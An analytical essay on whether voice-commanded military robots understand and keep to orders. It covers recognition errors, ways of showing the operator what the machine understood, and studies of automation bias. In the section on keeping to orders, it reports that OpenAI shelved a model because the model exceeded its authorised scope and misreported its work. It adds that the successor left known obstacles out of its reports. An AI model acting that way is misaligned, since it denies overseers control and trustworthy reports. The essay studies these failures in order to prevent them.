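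The list contained common office objects such as "table", "chair" and "person". The software always chooses the label with the highest score, so it gives an answer even if the object isn't on the list. If a military system's list included "truck" and "car" but not "ambulance", the software would label an ambulance leaving the farm as a truck or a car. Designers could add a minimum score below which the software returns "unknown". They would then have to test how often that threshold rejects real trucks and how often the software still labels ambulances as trucks or cars.

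The low score for identifying objects also affects commands that require that step. To carry out "go to the chair", the robot has to recognise the command, identify the chair and drive there. If errors at these steps are independent, the chance that all three succeed is 0.9913 × 0.5520 × 0.9796, or about 54%. The paper's abstract includes the two high figures but not the low one. CLIP is an early model of its kind, so 55% doesn't show how well current systems perform, but any chain of steps will be less reliable than its weakest step unless later steps can correct earlier mistakes.

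This is a good reason to publish a score for each stage as well as for the whole task, and it is why Krishnan and Ting keep the stages of their proposed system separate. Quartey's evaluation separates understanding the instruction, finding the right places and objects, getting the order of events right, and producing a successful plan. With separate scores, a buyer can tell whether a robot needs a better camera or a better language model.

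All of this still requires a person who knows what the order meant. Telkes and colleagues note that software can learn to connect words with actions, but only a person can verify that it has learned the right connection. They conclude that this uncertainty may be unacceptable in safety-critical work and prefer a fixed vocabulary in which each word directly triggers a known action. Their approach gives up much of the flexibility that makes spoken orders attractive.

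*Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (Marge, Espy-Wilson and Ward, 2020), a workshop report whose lead author worked at the US Army's research laboratory, argues instead that developers can't assume a robot will ever understand a user's intent with complete certainty, so it should keep several interpretations open and track how likely each one is. For the farm order, the robot might give the northern farm 60% and the southern farm 40%. This reflects the robot's uncertainty better than a single confident answer, and it gives the software a reason to ask which farm was meant. But the report also warns that simple representations that people can inspect may not be adequate for this. A commander can check one outlined farm at a glance, but would find it much harder to check a dozen possible tasks with a probability attached to each.

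### Understanding an order and keeping to it

A machine could pass all these tests and still do more than the order allowed. OpenAI found this problem in GPT-6.1 Astra, a general-purpose model it had planned to release in October 2026, and shelved the model in late September after internal tests. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on the reasons. One was what the company calls "scope authorization". The model would continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe. It also wasn't always honest about what it had and hadn't done.

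The previous model had done well on a related test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes how the company gave models a difficult or impossible task to see whether they would go beyond what it had authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards used in its public version, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%. The company may have used other tests for GPT-6.1, so the results aren't strictly comparable. Still, Jain said GPT-6.1 was worse than its predecessor in this respect, so an army can't assume an updated model will keep to its orders because the old one did.

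The case shows that military robots need separate tests for understanding and obedience. A robot might state the farm order perfectly, including a ban on firing, and then break the ban when a truck doesn't stop. Checking its interpretation beforehand would not have caught that. The finding about honesty also matters, because a commander who can't see the road may have only the robot's report that it is blocked. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. According to OpenAI's safety documentation, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

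The case can't show how often a military robot would exceed its orders, because OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model that could use software tools, and the press accounts give no failure rate for GPT-6.1. An orchestrator that can send only a few approved commands has fewer ways to exceed its orders, although one of those commands may be to open fire. Making a robot more cautious isn't a complete solution, because one that stopped to ask permission at every obstacle could stay within its orders but fail to carry them out. Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and "laziness", meaning that a model gives up when it meets difficulty.

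### Conditions the tests left out

The four command experiments took place in conditions very different from a battlefield. They published a separate score for only one type of noise, which resembled the fairly steady sound of a restaurant, without gunfire. An explosion can cover a whole word, and a commander may most need to say "stop" when the fighting is loudest.

None of the experiments tested deliberate deception, such as imitating the user's voice, playing a false command through a loudspeaker or disguising an object to fool the camera. Deception needs separate tests from random noise, because an enemy can look for an input that makes the system fail and use it repeatedly. A system that is right 99% of the time despite random noise could then be wrong every time.

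The tests also used places that were known in advance. Both 2024 systems looked up destinations in a list of stored coordinates, and Srivastava and Dames assumed that the robot already had the building's layout. A farm that a platoon first saw that morning would not be on such a list, so the software would have to find it from the commander's description, on a map that may be out of date.

The drone system also depended on a network connection. It recognised speech on a local computer but used cloud services to interpret the commands and write the code. If jamming cut the connection, the software could still transcribe "stop any truck that leaves" but could not turn it into a task.

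Everyday conditions are also less controlled than these tests. Marge and colleagues note that a robot working among several people has to detect whether a remark is meant for it. If the commander tells her sergeant to stop a truck, the robot beside him shouldn't move. They also observe that users often fall back on set phrases and a few routines that they know will work. This could raise scores in a long experiment without the machine improving, and soldiers may drop those phrases when they are frightened. The workshop report warns more generally that success in demonstrations does not predict success in deployment very well, partly because organisers can arrange for the robot to know everything relevant in advance.

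Finally, each of the four teams tested a system it had built. That is normal for early research, but developers know which phrases their software handles well, and they choose the room, the commands and the rule for success. An independent team might set a harder test. Nwankwo and Rueckert have made their code public, as have Telkes and colleagues, so others could repeat both tests with new speakers, a running engine and a few orders the robot should refuse.

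## Ways to show the operator what the machine understood

A commander can work with a machine that sometimes misunderstands orders if she catches the mistakes before the vehicles act on them. Designers can help her do this in several ways, each of which shows her a different step between speech and action.

| Method | What the commander gets for the farm order | Stage exposed | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
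| Read-back | Her own thirteen words | Speech recognition | 5 seconds |
| Back brief | The task and planned action in other words | Task extraction, some planning | 11 seconds |
| Marks on a map or video | An outlined farm, a boxed truck | Grounding | A few seconds each |
| Plan preview | A simulation of the vehicles' movements | Planning | 10 to 20 seconds, speeded up |
| Formal specification | A logical rule, or its translation into English | Task extraction, some grounding | 20 seconds or more |
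| Clarifying question | "The northern farm or the southern one?" | Whichever stage the software is unsure about | 5 seconds |

These times are estimates that assume speech at 150 words a minute and reading at 240, and they leave out processing and corrections. Most of the work described below proposes a method or tests the software behind it, which is easier than testing whether people notice when the machine has misunderstood an order.

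### Read-back and back brief

In a read-back, the software speaks or displays the words it recognised. If the commander says "stop any truck that leaves" and hears back "spot any truck that leaves", she can correct it at once. But the engine noise that caused the error can also keep her from noticing it, especially since she expects to hear her own word. A screen avoids this problem, but she has to take her eyes off the road to read it. The read-back also has to come from the transcript that the rest of the software will use, because a recording of her voice would sound right even if the software had misheard her.

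In a back brief, the machine restates the order in different words and adds what it plans to do. It might reply, "Two drones will watch the northern farm. If a truck leaves, the robot will park across the track. It will not fire. This continues until you cancel it."

The commander can learn from those 28 words which farm the software chose, how it interpreted "stop" and when the order ends, but they don't mention ambulances. To object, she would have to notice the omission, which is probably harder than noticing an error. Designers could help by making the software fill in the same headings every time, so that this message would include "exceptions: none".

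In *Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, De Cubber and Doroftei (2026) propose software that would give the operator something close to a back brief. It would turn a short command, such as "observe the area north of the building", into a record of the task type, the place or time, and any stated constraints. It could show this record to the operator, and it would summarise the planned actions before the drones carry them out. De Cubber and Doroftei work at Belgium's Royal Military Academy, and Belgian Defence helped fund the research.

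The software would accept only task types from a fixed list and avoid assumptions that the operator hasn't stated. The second rule is hard to keep. The sample command doesn't say how far north the area extends, so the software has to choose a boundary or ask the operator for one. According to the paper, freer language needs more elaborate interpretation and may make the drones less predictable. The paper is conceptual and includes no test with operators.

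### Marks on a map and previews of the plan

A description can match the commander's words and still refer to the wrong thing. Quartey describes LIMP, a system that turns an instruction into a formal task and finds the objects it mentions on a three-dimensional map built from the robot's own images. LIMP interprets "left of" and "behind" from the origin of that map, not from where the speaker is standing. If the commander is looking at a barn from the side opposite the origin and says "the truck left of the barn", the software will choose the truck on her right. A back brief that repeated "left of the barn" would sound correct, but a box drawn around the chosen truck would reveal the mistake.

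Most of LIMP's errors at this stage came from the object detector, which sometimes mislabeled things. Users could see where the software had placed each object, but the version Quartey evaluated had no interactive way to correct a label. A military display would need to let a commander who sees that the software has marked the wrong truck tap the right one.

A plan preview shows what the vehicles will do at those places. *VernaCopter* (Van de Laar, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents one for a simulated drone. A language model translates the user's command into a formal rule, and a second model corrects the rule's grammar. An optimiser then calculates a path that satisfies the rule, and a simulator shows the flight on screen. The user accepts the path, or rejects it and explains in ordinary language what should change.

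VernaCopter also checks the path without the user. A program describes the path in text, stating for each object whether the drone is always inside its boundary, always outside, or inside only at certain times. Another language model compares this description with the original task and suggests corrections. This can catch a path that skips a destination. But the checking model relies on the same English command, so if the command could refer to either of two farms, the model may approve a path to the wrong one.

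A preview, like symbols on a map, can't show conditional behaviour unless the condition occurs in it. For the farm order, the preview would have to simulate a truck leaving the farm, and an ambulance to show whether the robot lets one through.

### An order as a logical rule

A formal specification states the task in a notation with fixed meanings. Suppose the commander says, "Get a drone to the farm within two minutes and keep it away from the clinic." If A is the area of the farm and Z is a zone around the clinic, the software can write this as

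G[0,T] ¬(p ∈ Z) ∧ F[0,120] (p ∈ A)

Here p is the drone's position and T is the last second of the mission. G means "always", F means "eventually", and the brackets give the period, in seconds, when each applies. The symbol ¬ means "not", ∈ means "is inside" and ∧ means "and". Under this rule, the drone must stay outside Z for the whole mission and be inside A at some moment in the first 120 seconds.

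This notation is *signal temporal logic*, which VernaCopter uses. It also gives each path a score, called its robustness, which is positive when the path satisfies the rule. For this rule, the score is the smaller of two margins:

robustness = min(closest distance to Z during the mission, greatest depth inside A in the first 120 seconds)

Both distances count as negative on the wrong side of the boundary. Suppose the commander means the northern farm, but the software has set A to the southern one. The drone reaches the southern farm in 95 seconds, is soon 30 metres inside the boundary, and never comes within 40 metres of Z. Its score is min(40, 30) = 30, so the plan satisfies the software's rule. If the drone never comes within 900 metres of the northern farm, its score under the rule the commander meant is −900 or lower. The software can't calculate that score because it doesn't have that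 rule.

A map would reveal the wrong farm, but some mistranslations don't show up on a map. If the model writes G[0,120] instead of G[0,T], the drone may fly over the clinic from the 121st second. Quartey gives another example:

F(k ∧ F f)

If k means "at the kitchen" and f means "at the fridge", this formula requires a fridge visit at or after the kitchen visit. It looks like "go to the kitchen, then the fridge", but it also allows an earlier fridge visit. If "check the gate, then enter the yard" were translated into a formula of this kind, a robot could satisfy it by entering the yard, checking the gate and then going back into the yard.

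Few commanders will read such formulas under fire, so LIMP translates them into English. It first shows the user the objects it has extracted, to confirm that they match the user's intention, and then does the same with the steps. If either list is wrong, the user explains the mistake and the language model tries again. In Quartey's example, the instruction "Bring the green plush toy to the whiteboard in front of it" becomes four steps totalling about 80 words. The steps are precise, but the user has to read them carefully. The first, for example, is that the robot should be near the toy and not have picked it up.

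Quartey compared LIMP's first translations, before any human correction, with two other planners, one that had a language model write a list of steps and one that had it write a program. All three used a version of GPT-4 from 2023. For 39 instructions that combined spatial descriptions with an order of events, LIMP got the sequence right in 92% of cases, against 41% and 38% for the others. It did less well when the user left something to be inferred, such as what to put on the yellow sofa for someone who likes fruit. On 25 such instructions, 76% of LIMP's plans succeeded, against 96% for the planner that wrote a list of steps. Formal rules therefore helped most when the instruction spelled out its constraints, whereas a machine would have to infer a commander's unstated intent, as in the fruit example.

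VernaCopter's results look even better. The researchers compared it with a planner in which the language model wrote the path directly. In a crowded space, VernaCopter reached the goal in all 50 trials and the other planner in 23 of 45. When the drone had to fetch a key before it could reach a chest, VernaCopter succeeded in all 50 trials and the other planner reached the goal in two.

But each set of trials repeated one command, so VernaCopter's 100 successes were translations of only two commands. The first was "Reach the goal while avoiding all obstacles", and the model's instructions included a worked example with almost the same wording. The software also received the name and boundary of every object, so it never had to find a farm. The experiment is good evidence that an optimiser draws better paths than a language model, but it provides little evidence about ambiguous orders. It also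 didn't test whether users would reject a path based on a mistranslation.

### Deciding when to ask

All these checks take time even when the machine has understood the order. A clarifying question wastes no time if the software asks it only when necessary, but the software then needs a way to tell when that is. VernaCopter's conversation mode avoids this problem by instructing the model always to ask at least one question, but a platoon commander would soon find it annoying to answer questions about orders that were already clear.

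*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used a statistical method called *conformal prediction*. A language model lists up to four possible actions, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a probability, and the software keeps those above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the human to choose.

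The threshold comes from past cases in which somebody has recorded the right answer. For each case, the software calculates

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option

A high score means that the model assigned the correct option a low probability. Suppose an army has 400 such cases and accepts a 5% error rate. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position 381, which is (400 + 1) × 0.95 rounded up. If that score is 0.88, the software keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.12.

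For the farm order, the model might give 70% to a roadblock at the northern farm, 20% to one at the southern farm, 6% to filming and 4% to everything else. Both roadblock options pass the threshold, so the robot asks which farm the commander meant. If the northern farm had received 90%, the robot would have acted without asking.

The guarantee is that

P(the correct option is among those kept) ≥ 95%

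The guarantee holds because, if the new order comes from the same source as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 401. The chance that it is no higher than the 381st-lowest old score is therefore at least 381/401, or just over 95%. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate, but if they are poor, the threshold falls and the robot asks more questions.

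This 95% is an average over all the sets of 400 cases the army might have collected. Nearly half of those sets would give a true figure below 95%. Ren and colleagues therefore used a stricter threshold, chosen so that 99% of calibration sets would meet the target. With 400 cases and a 95% target, that threshold is the 390th smallest score.

The guarantee also covers all orders together, so the error rate can be higher for one kind of order. If 4% of orders involve ambulances, the software could misread every one of them and still meet the 95% target. The error rate can also exceed 5% among the orders the robot carries out without asking. If the robot asks about 60 orders in 100 and all five errors fall among the other 40, one in eight of those 40 would be wrong, and the commander would have no warning.

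In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which the model knew. With the method, 76% of plans were correct, against a target of 75%, compared with 41% when the robot never asked for help. But the robot asked for help in 58% of steps and in 92% of the 50 trials. The researchers simulated the person's preferences and assumed the answers to the robot's questions were always right. They also assumed the text given to the model described the relevant objects correctly, which may not be true if the description comes from a camera on a smoky road.

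Later researchers have tried to target the questions better. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold, and reports that robots asked for help less often than with the comparison methods. In *Take That for Me* (2025), the robot first tries to work out which object the user means and asks a question only if that fails. This would suit an order like "stop that truck", but a robot that confidently picks the wrong truck still won't ask.

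*AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, with 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions that the researchers generated with language models and checked themselves. In one pair, the robot is told to pour coffee "into a mug" or "into a ceramic mug" when there are several mugs. A good robot should ask which mug only after the first instruction. It should always ask about personal preferences but seldom about common sense, such as whether to wash vegetables for a salad. The researchers allow more obvious questions where safety is at stake, which seems right for weapons too.

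The researchers tested three methods based on conformal prediction, including the one from 2023, and none worked well. They concluded that a language model's own probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. The models dated from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The researchers also didn't evaluate the questions a robot would ask, and a robot can detect its own uncertainty and still ask about the wrong thing.

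### When battle differs from the calibration data

The guarantee depends on new orders coming from the same source as the old ones. An army will probably collect its 400 cases in training, where commanders speak calmly and know the ground. In battle they will shorten their orders, refer to places nobody has mapped and face an enemy who wants the machine to fail. Scores that were rare in training may then be common, and the 381st smallest would no longer be the right cut-off.

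Statisticians measure such a change by the *total variation distance*, d, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any one event. For a fixed threshold,

coverage in battle ≥ coverage in training − d

If training coverage is 95% and d is 0.3, the army can count on only 65% coverage. If d is 0.95 or more, the guaranteed coverage is zero. Nobody can measure d before a battle.

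The actual loss may be smaller. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that a change, such as a robot starting farther from the obstacles, doesn't matter if it leaves the robot's pattern of errors much the same. *C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, calibrated a model on school mathematics and tested it on much harder science questions, and coverage stayed well above the theoretical minimum. But nobody in that test was trying to exploit the threshold, as an enemy would.

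Other researchers adjust the threshold to the new conditions. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new prompt. When the subject changed in a standard set of exam questions, this method came closer to the promised coverage than the ordinary one. An army could likewise give more weight to night exercises before a night attack, but this can't help much if none of the 400 cases resembles the attack. Fresh data would be better. Ren and colleagues needed only about an hour and a half to label 400 simple cases, but somebody would first have to give the new orders under realistic conditions.

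### Does the restatement describe the real plan?

A machine can give a fluent account of its plan that has no connection with the plan. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) describes a chat interface for underwater vehicles that Britain's defence research laboratory helped to fund. An operator can ask why a vehicle is spiralling upwards and learn that it is getting a GPS fix. The answer comes from a separate model, not from the software that steers the vehicle. The researchers built this model from explanations an expert gave of the vehicle's behaviour while watching videos of missions. It compares the possible reasons with the mission's current status and history.

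This works with any steering software, even if nobody can interpret it. But if the vehicle spirals for a reason the expert never considered, the operator may get a plausible but wrong explanation. The researchers left testing with users for later work.

An orchestrator could have the same fault. If a language model writes the back brief from the commander's original order, the brief may describe a roadblock while the task record contains "disable the vehicle". She would approve a roadblock, but the vehicles would open fire. The back brief has to come from the record or plan that the vehicles will use.

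LIMP does this by translating the formal rule its planner works from into English with fixed substitutions, so a change in the rule changes the text. VernaCopter describes the path its planner has calculated, so the description can also reveal the planner's mistakes. But it covers only where the drone goes, and a military version would have to include what the weapons do.

Some robots have no such record, because a learned model turns camera images directly into movements. For these robots, Quartey trains one model to produce both the movements and a prediction of their effects. Two separate models could disagree even if each were right on average. If a robot can pass a barn on either side, one model might choose left while the other predicts right. In benchmark tests, the single model's predictions closely matched what happened when the robot carried out the movements. However, a prediction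 can't confirm that something has happened, such as a truck stopping.

Even an accurate restatement goes out of date if the software changes the plan after the commander approves it. Designers could tie her approval to one version of the task and require new approval whenever the farm, the force allowed or the end time changes. Small route changes could go ahead without her approval.

An army can plant errors to test whether the machine's back brief reflects its plan. It could change "block" to "fire" in the task record, leave the spoken order alone and see whether the back brief changes. If the back brief still describes a roadblock, it isn't based on the task record. The army could then show commanders the same planted errors and measure how many they reject and how long they take. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could lead commanders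 to approve a wrong plan even when the display shows it accurately.

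## Experiments on people supervising automated systems

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that automation bias can cause. In an *error of commission*, a person follows wrong guidance from a machine, as when a commander approves a roadblock at the wrong farm. In an *error of omission*, she fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, if the orchestrator doesn't ask about ambulances, she may not think of them. Most of the experiments below measure only errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

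### Following wrong advice

The largest experiment on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), asked 9,000 civilian adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds, and the picture hid some of the features they needed. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right or wrong.

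People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was random, it contradicted their first answer about half the time. Few people abandon an answer that an adviser has just confirmed, so participants probably switched in nearly half the cases of disagreement. Some of these changes corrected mistakes, so not all of them were automation bias. Participants also had good reason to doubt themselves, since they averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds without a time limit, and guessing would have produced 2.5.

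Horowitz and Kahn mainly studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. The predicted chance of people changing their answer on an AI's advice was 20% for those with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make soldiers slightly more inclined to defer to a machine. But the differences are small, and the researchers measured what people already knew and did not test the effect of training.

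*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found even more deference in a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 undergraduates saw eight images in succession for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, which had told them it could make mistakes, agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

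When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer in 58.3% of cases. Their initial answers were right in 72.1% of trials, but only 53.8% of their final answers were right when the robot disagreed. They reversed wrong answers more often than right ones. If they had reversed both equally often, only about 46% of those final answers would have been right. Students who kept their answer had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who reversed it.

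A commander usually knows what she meant better than a student remembers a symbol he saw briefly, so 58% is probably too high for an order she has just given. But she may be as unsure as the students if the screen shows two similar farm tracks and she has seen only one of them, from the road.

### Do training and experience help?

Soldiers might do better than civilians, since they train for decisions of this kind. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, who took the aircraft test in May 2025, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Using a statistical model, they estimated that in the easier rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it and civilians had an 18.2% chance. The paper also reports 3.9% and 9.0%, but those are shares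 of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was right.

This is encouraging, but the cadets differed from the civilians in many ways besides their training. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians. They also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and earned a small course credit for it. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they can't prove training caused it. The cadets had also not yet served as officers.

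Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust, but this figure is doubtful. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds. About 44% of rounds came with AI advice, which implies roughly 520 easier rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516. According to the paper, the analysis kept only rounds in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but that would have left about half as many. The 516 rounds therefore seem to include some in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Because the researchers counted keeping an answer as rejecting the advice, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as averse to algorithms.

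Other research suggests that people check more carefully when the work is their own. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Five of the nine that found it tested online crowd workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. A platoon commander has a stake in where her robot aims, so experiments on crowd workers may overstate how prone she is to automation bias.

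People also describe themselves as wary of machines. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often doubted that a robot understood morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people may defer to a machine without realising it, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a count of how often they accept bad advice.

### Explanations, uncertainty and workload

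Designers can also try to make errors easier to see. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), participants played the operator of a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent recommended one plan and offered an alternative. The researchers varied how much the display showed about the agent, with eight missions at each of three levels. The agent was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

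Participants performed better and trusted the agent more as the display showed more information, and neither their workload nor their response time increased. The researchers contrast this with earlier work in which transparency improved performance but required more time and effort. The result suggests that a commander could get a fuller account of a plan without falling behind, at least if the designers present it well.

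It is less clear whether the display should also show how unsure the software is. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty to the interface did not raise operators' trust any further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of another interface for managing unmanned vehicles, showing uncertainty seemed to make the interface less usable, yet operators performed better. An army that chose its orchestrator by asking soldiers which display they liked could therefore end up with one they perform worse with.

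Users of an underwater-vehicle interface told Chiyah Garcia and colleagues informally that phrases such as "it is likely" might reduce confidence in the system. The researchers suggest that such wording may not suit high-risk work. But if the software can't determine which of two farms the commander means, she should have less confidence in it, and hiding the uncertainty would keep her confident when she needs to check again.

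Designers can also use senses other than sight. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people monitored a ground vehicle and a drone for hazards, with visual signals, touch signals or both. Touch signals, alone or with visual ones, improved awareness without adding to workload. This could help a commander who is watching the road. However, participants rated their own awareness in a questionnaire, and someone watching the wrong farm might still give a high rating.

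People using software built on language models often have to look for mistakes in too much text, because the software can produce a long record of its reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer, including a test of whether a new interface helps people find errors. The stated aim is a record that informs people without overwhelming them. A commander under fire would presumably tolerate much less detail than an office worker.

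### Rare errors, fatigue and haste

A good orchestrator would seldom misread an order, which makes each error harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Better software may therefore not solve the problem, because people may miss a larger share of the errors it still makes.

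An experiment on radiologists shows how quickly a good record can build trust. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% and 19.8% correctly.

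The radiologists were doing a task from their own profession, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts largely escape automation bias. Experience clearly helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion, and some of the mammograms may have been difficult for anyone.

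*Vigilance*, the ability to keep paying attention during long, monotonous monitoring, declines with time and lack of sleep. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues tested this in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025). Their participants were active-duty military personnel formally trained to search sonar scans for threats on the sea floor. The 36 people in the analysis stayed awake for more than 24 hours and completed four sessions. In three of them, software highlighted possible targets, with some false alarms and some misses.

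Participants were as accurate in later sessions with the software as in earlier ones, even as they grew tired. But their confidence became less reliable as a sign of whether they were right, and they trusted the software less. A tired commander might therefore still catch many errors but be worse at judging when to check again. The experiment can't show that the software prevented a decline in accuracy, because the only session without it took place while everyone was alert.

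Smith and colleagues cite research on a simulated drone task in which people complied less with alerts from a system that often gave false alarms. If an orchestrator queries most orders, its commander could get into the habit of tapping through the questions, including the one about which farm she meant.

In nearly all of these experiments, the machine was wrong far more often than an army would accept.

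| Experiment | Participants | How often the machine was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 civilians | About half the time |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets, compared with 702 civilians | About half the time |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 undergraduates | About half the time |
| *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* | People playing the role of a vehicle operator | 3 missions in 8 |
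| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 12 of the last 40 cases |
| Smith and colleagues | 36 active-duty military personnel | Some false alarms and misses, in the same pattern each session |

If an orchestrator misreads one order in 200 and a commander gives 20 orders a day, it will misread one of her orders every ten days on average, after about 199 correct readings. Ten correct suggestions were enough for the radiologists to find the fake product credible, so her trust would probably be much stronger than theirs. The experiments with random advice may therefore understate the danger, although their participants had less reason to be careful than she does.

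Evidence on the effect of haste is weaker. Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer on an AI's advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds combined time pressure with a worse view of the aircraft, which is itself a sensible reason to rely on advice, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of having less time. Reports of people approving targets hastily in war can't isolate it either, because too many other things differ between attacks.

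### How many machines one person can supervise

Checking also takes time away from other machines. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, use a robot's *neglect time*, N, as a measure of its autonomy. This is how long the robot can work acceptably without attention. If each interaction takes a time I, the robot occupies this share of a person's attention:

attention demand = I ÷ (N + I)

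*Fan-out* is the number of machines one person can supervise before some are neglected. It is the inverse of that share:

fan-out = (N + I) ÷ I = N ÷ I + 1

If a robot can be left alone for 180 seconds and each interaction takes 20, one person can manage 180 ÷ 20 + 1 = 10 robots, a number called the fan-out. The added 1 is the robot the person is dealing with while the others work alone. An interpretation check that adds 15 seconds to each interaction would reduce the fan-out to 180 ÷ 35 + 1, or about six. A read-back that adds five seconds would reduce it to about eight.

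A commander who added the check but kept all ten robots would take 315 seconds to deal with the other nine before returning to the first, so each robot would be left alone for 135 seconds longer than is safe. She would be under strong pressure to skip the check, and skipping it would cause no visible problem until the software misread an order.

The time a person spends on each interaction with a robot is hard to measure directly because some of it is spent thinking. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measure how long a robot stays active after an instruction and how many robots people manage in practice, then calculate the interaction time from those. If robots stay active for 200 seconds and people can run eight of them, each interaction must take about 25 seconds of attention, including time spent thinking.

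The formula describes an ideal case. In *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) point out that it assumes an operator who attends to one robot after another and never has to deal with a false alarm. The simple version also assumes that the robots are alike, their tasks are independent and no two need help at once. In the example, ten robots at 20 seconds each take up the whole 200-second cycle, so the commander would have no time to look at the road, talk to her sergeant or deal with two trucks leaving together.

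Neglect time also depends on the robot having the right task. A robot that is told to "stop" trucks but hears "spot" may film them competently for hours, so a test of its driving and camera work would give it a long neglect time. But the commander can safely leave it alone only until the first truck reaches the gate.

The limit may not apply to swarms, because one order can direct many vehicles. In exercises run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, one person has supervised more than 100. If twelve drones act as a single unit and the earlier times still apply, a commander who can supervise six units can supervise 72 drones. The 15-second check would then take little more than a second per drone. But one misread order would send twelve drones to the wrong farm, and a plan for twelve vehicles takes longer to inspect than a plan for one.

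Developers often test software for supervising automated systems without a human operator. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) describes a system that turns one instruction into a reconnaissance mission for several drones. The researchers ran 255 simulated missions and found a simple rule for mission time, which an operator could use to decide how many drones to send. The study had no human participants, and the researchers present its implications for operators as hypotheses for a later study.

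### Would people notice a misread order?

Spotting a misread order is a different task from spotting a wrong target recommendation. In the aircraft test, the evidence is in the picture, and a participant may be unable to see it. A commander checking for a misread order can rely on knowing what she meant, such as whether she wanted a roadblock. None of the students in the drone simulation had this advantage, and neither would someone else watching the screen, such as a sergeant who didn't hear the order.

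A soldier checking the machine's understanding of an order also has more to compare than the participant did. The participant had only one judgment to compare with the target recommendation, friend or enemy, and she had just made it herself. A machine's interpretation of the farm order can be wrong about the place, the force allowed, the end time or the exceptions, and the display may show only some of these. A missing exception for ambulances could lead to an error of omission, which Kahn and colleagues could not measure.

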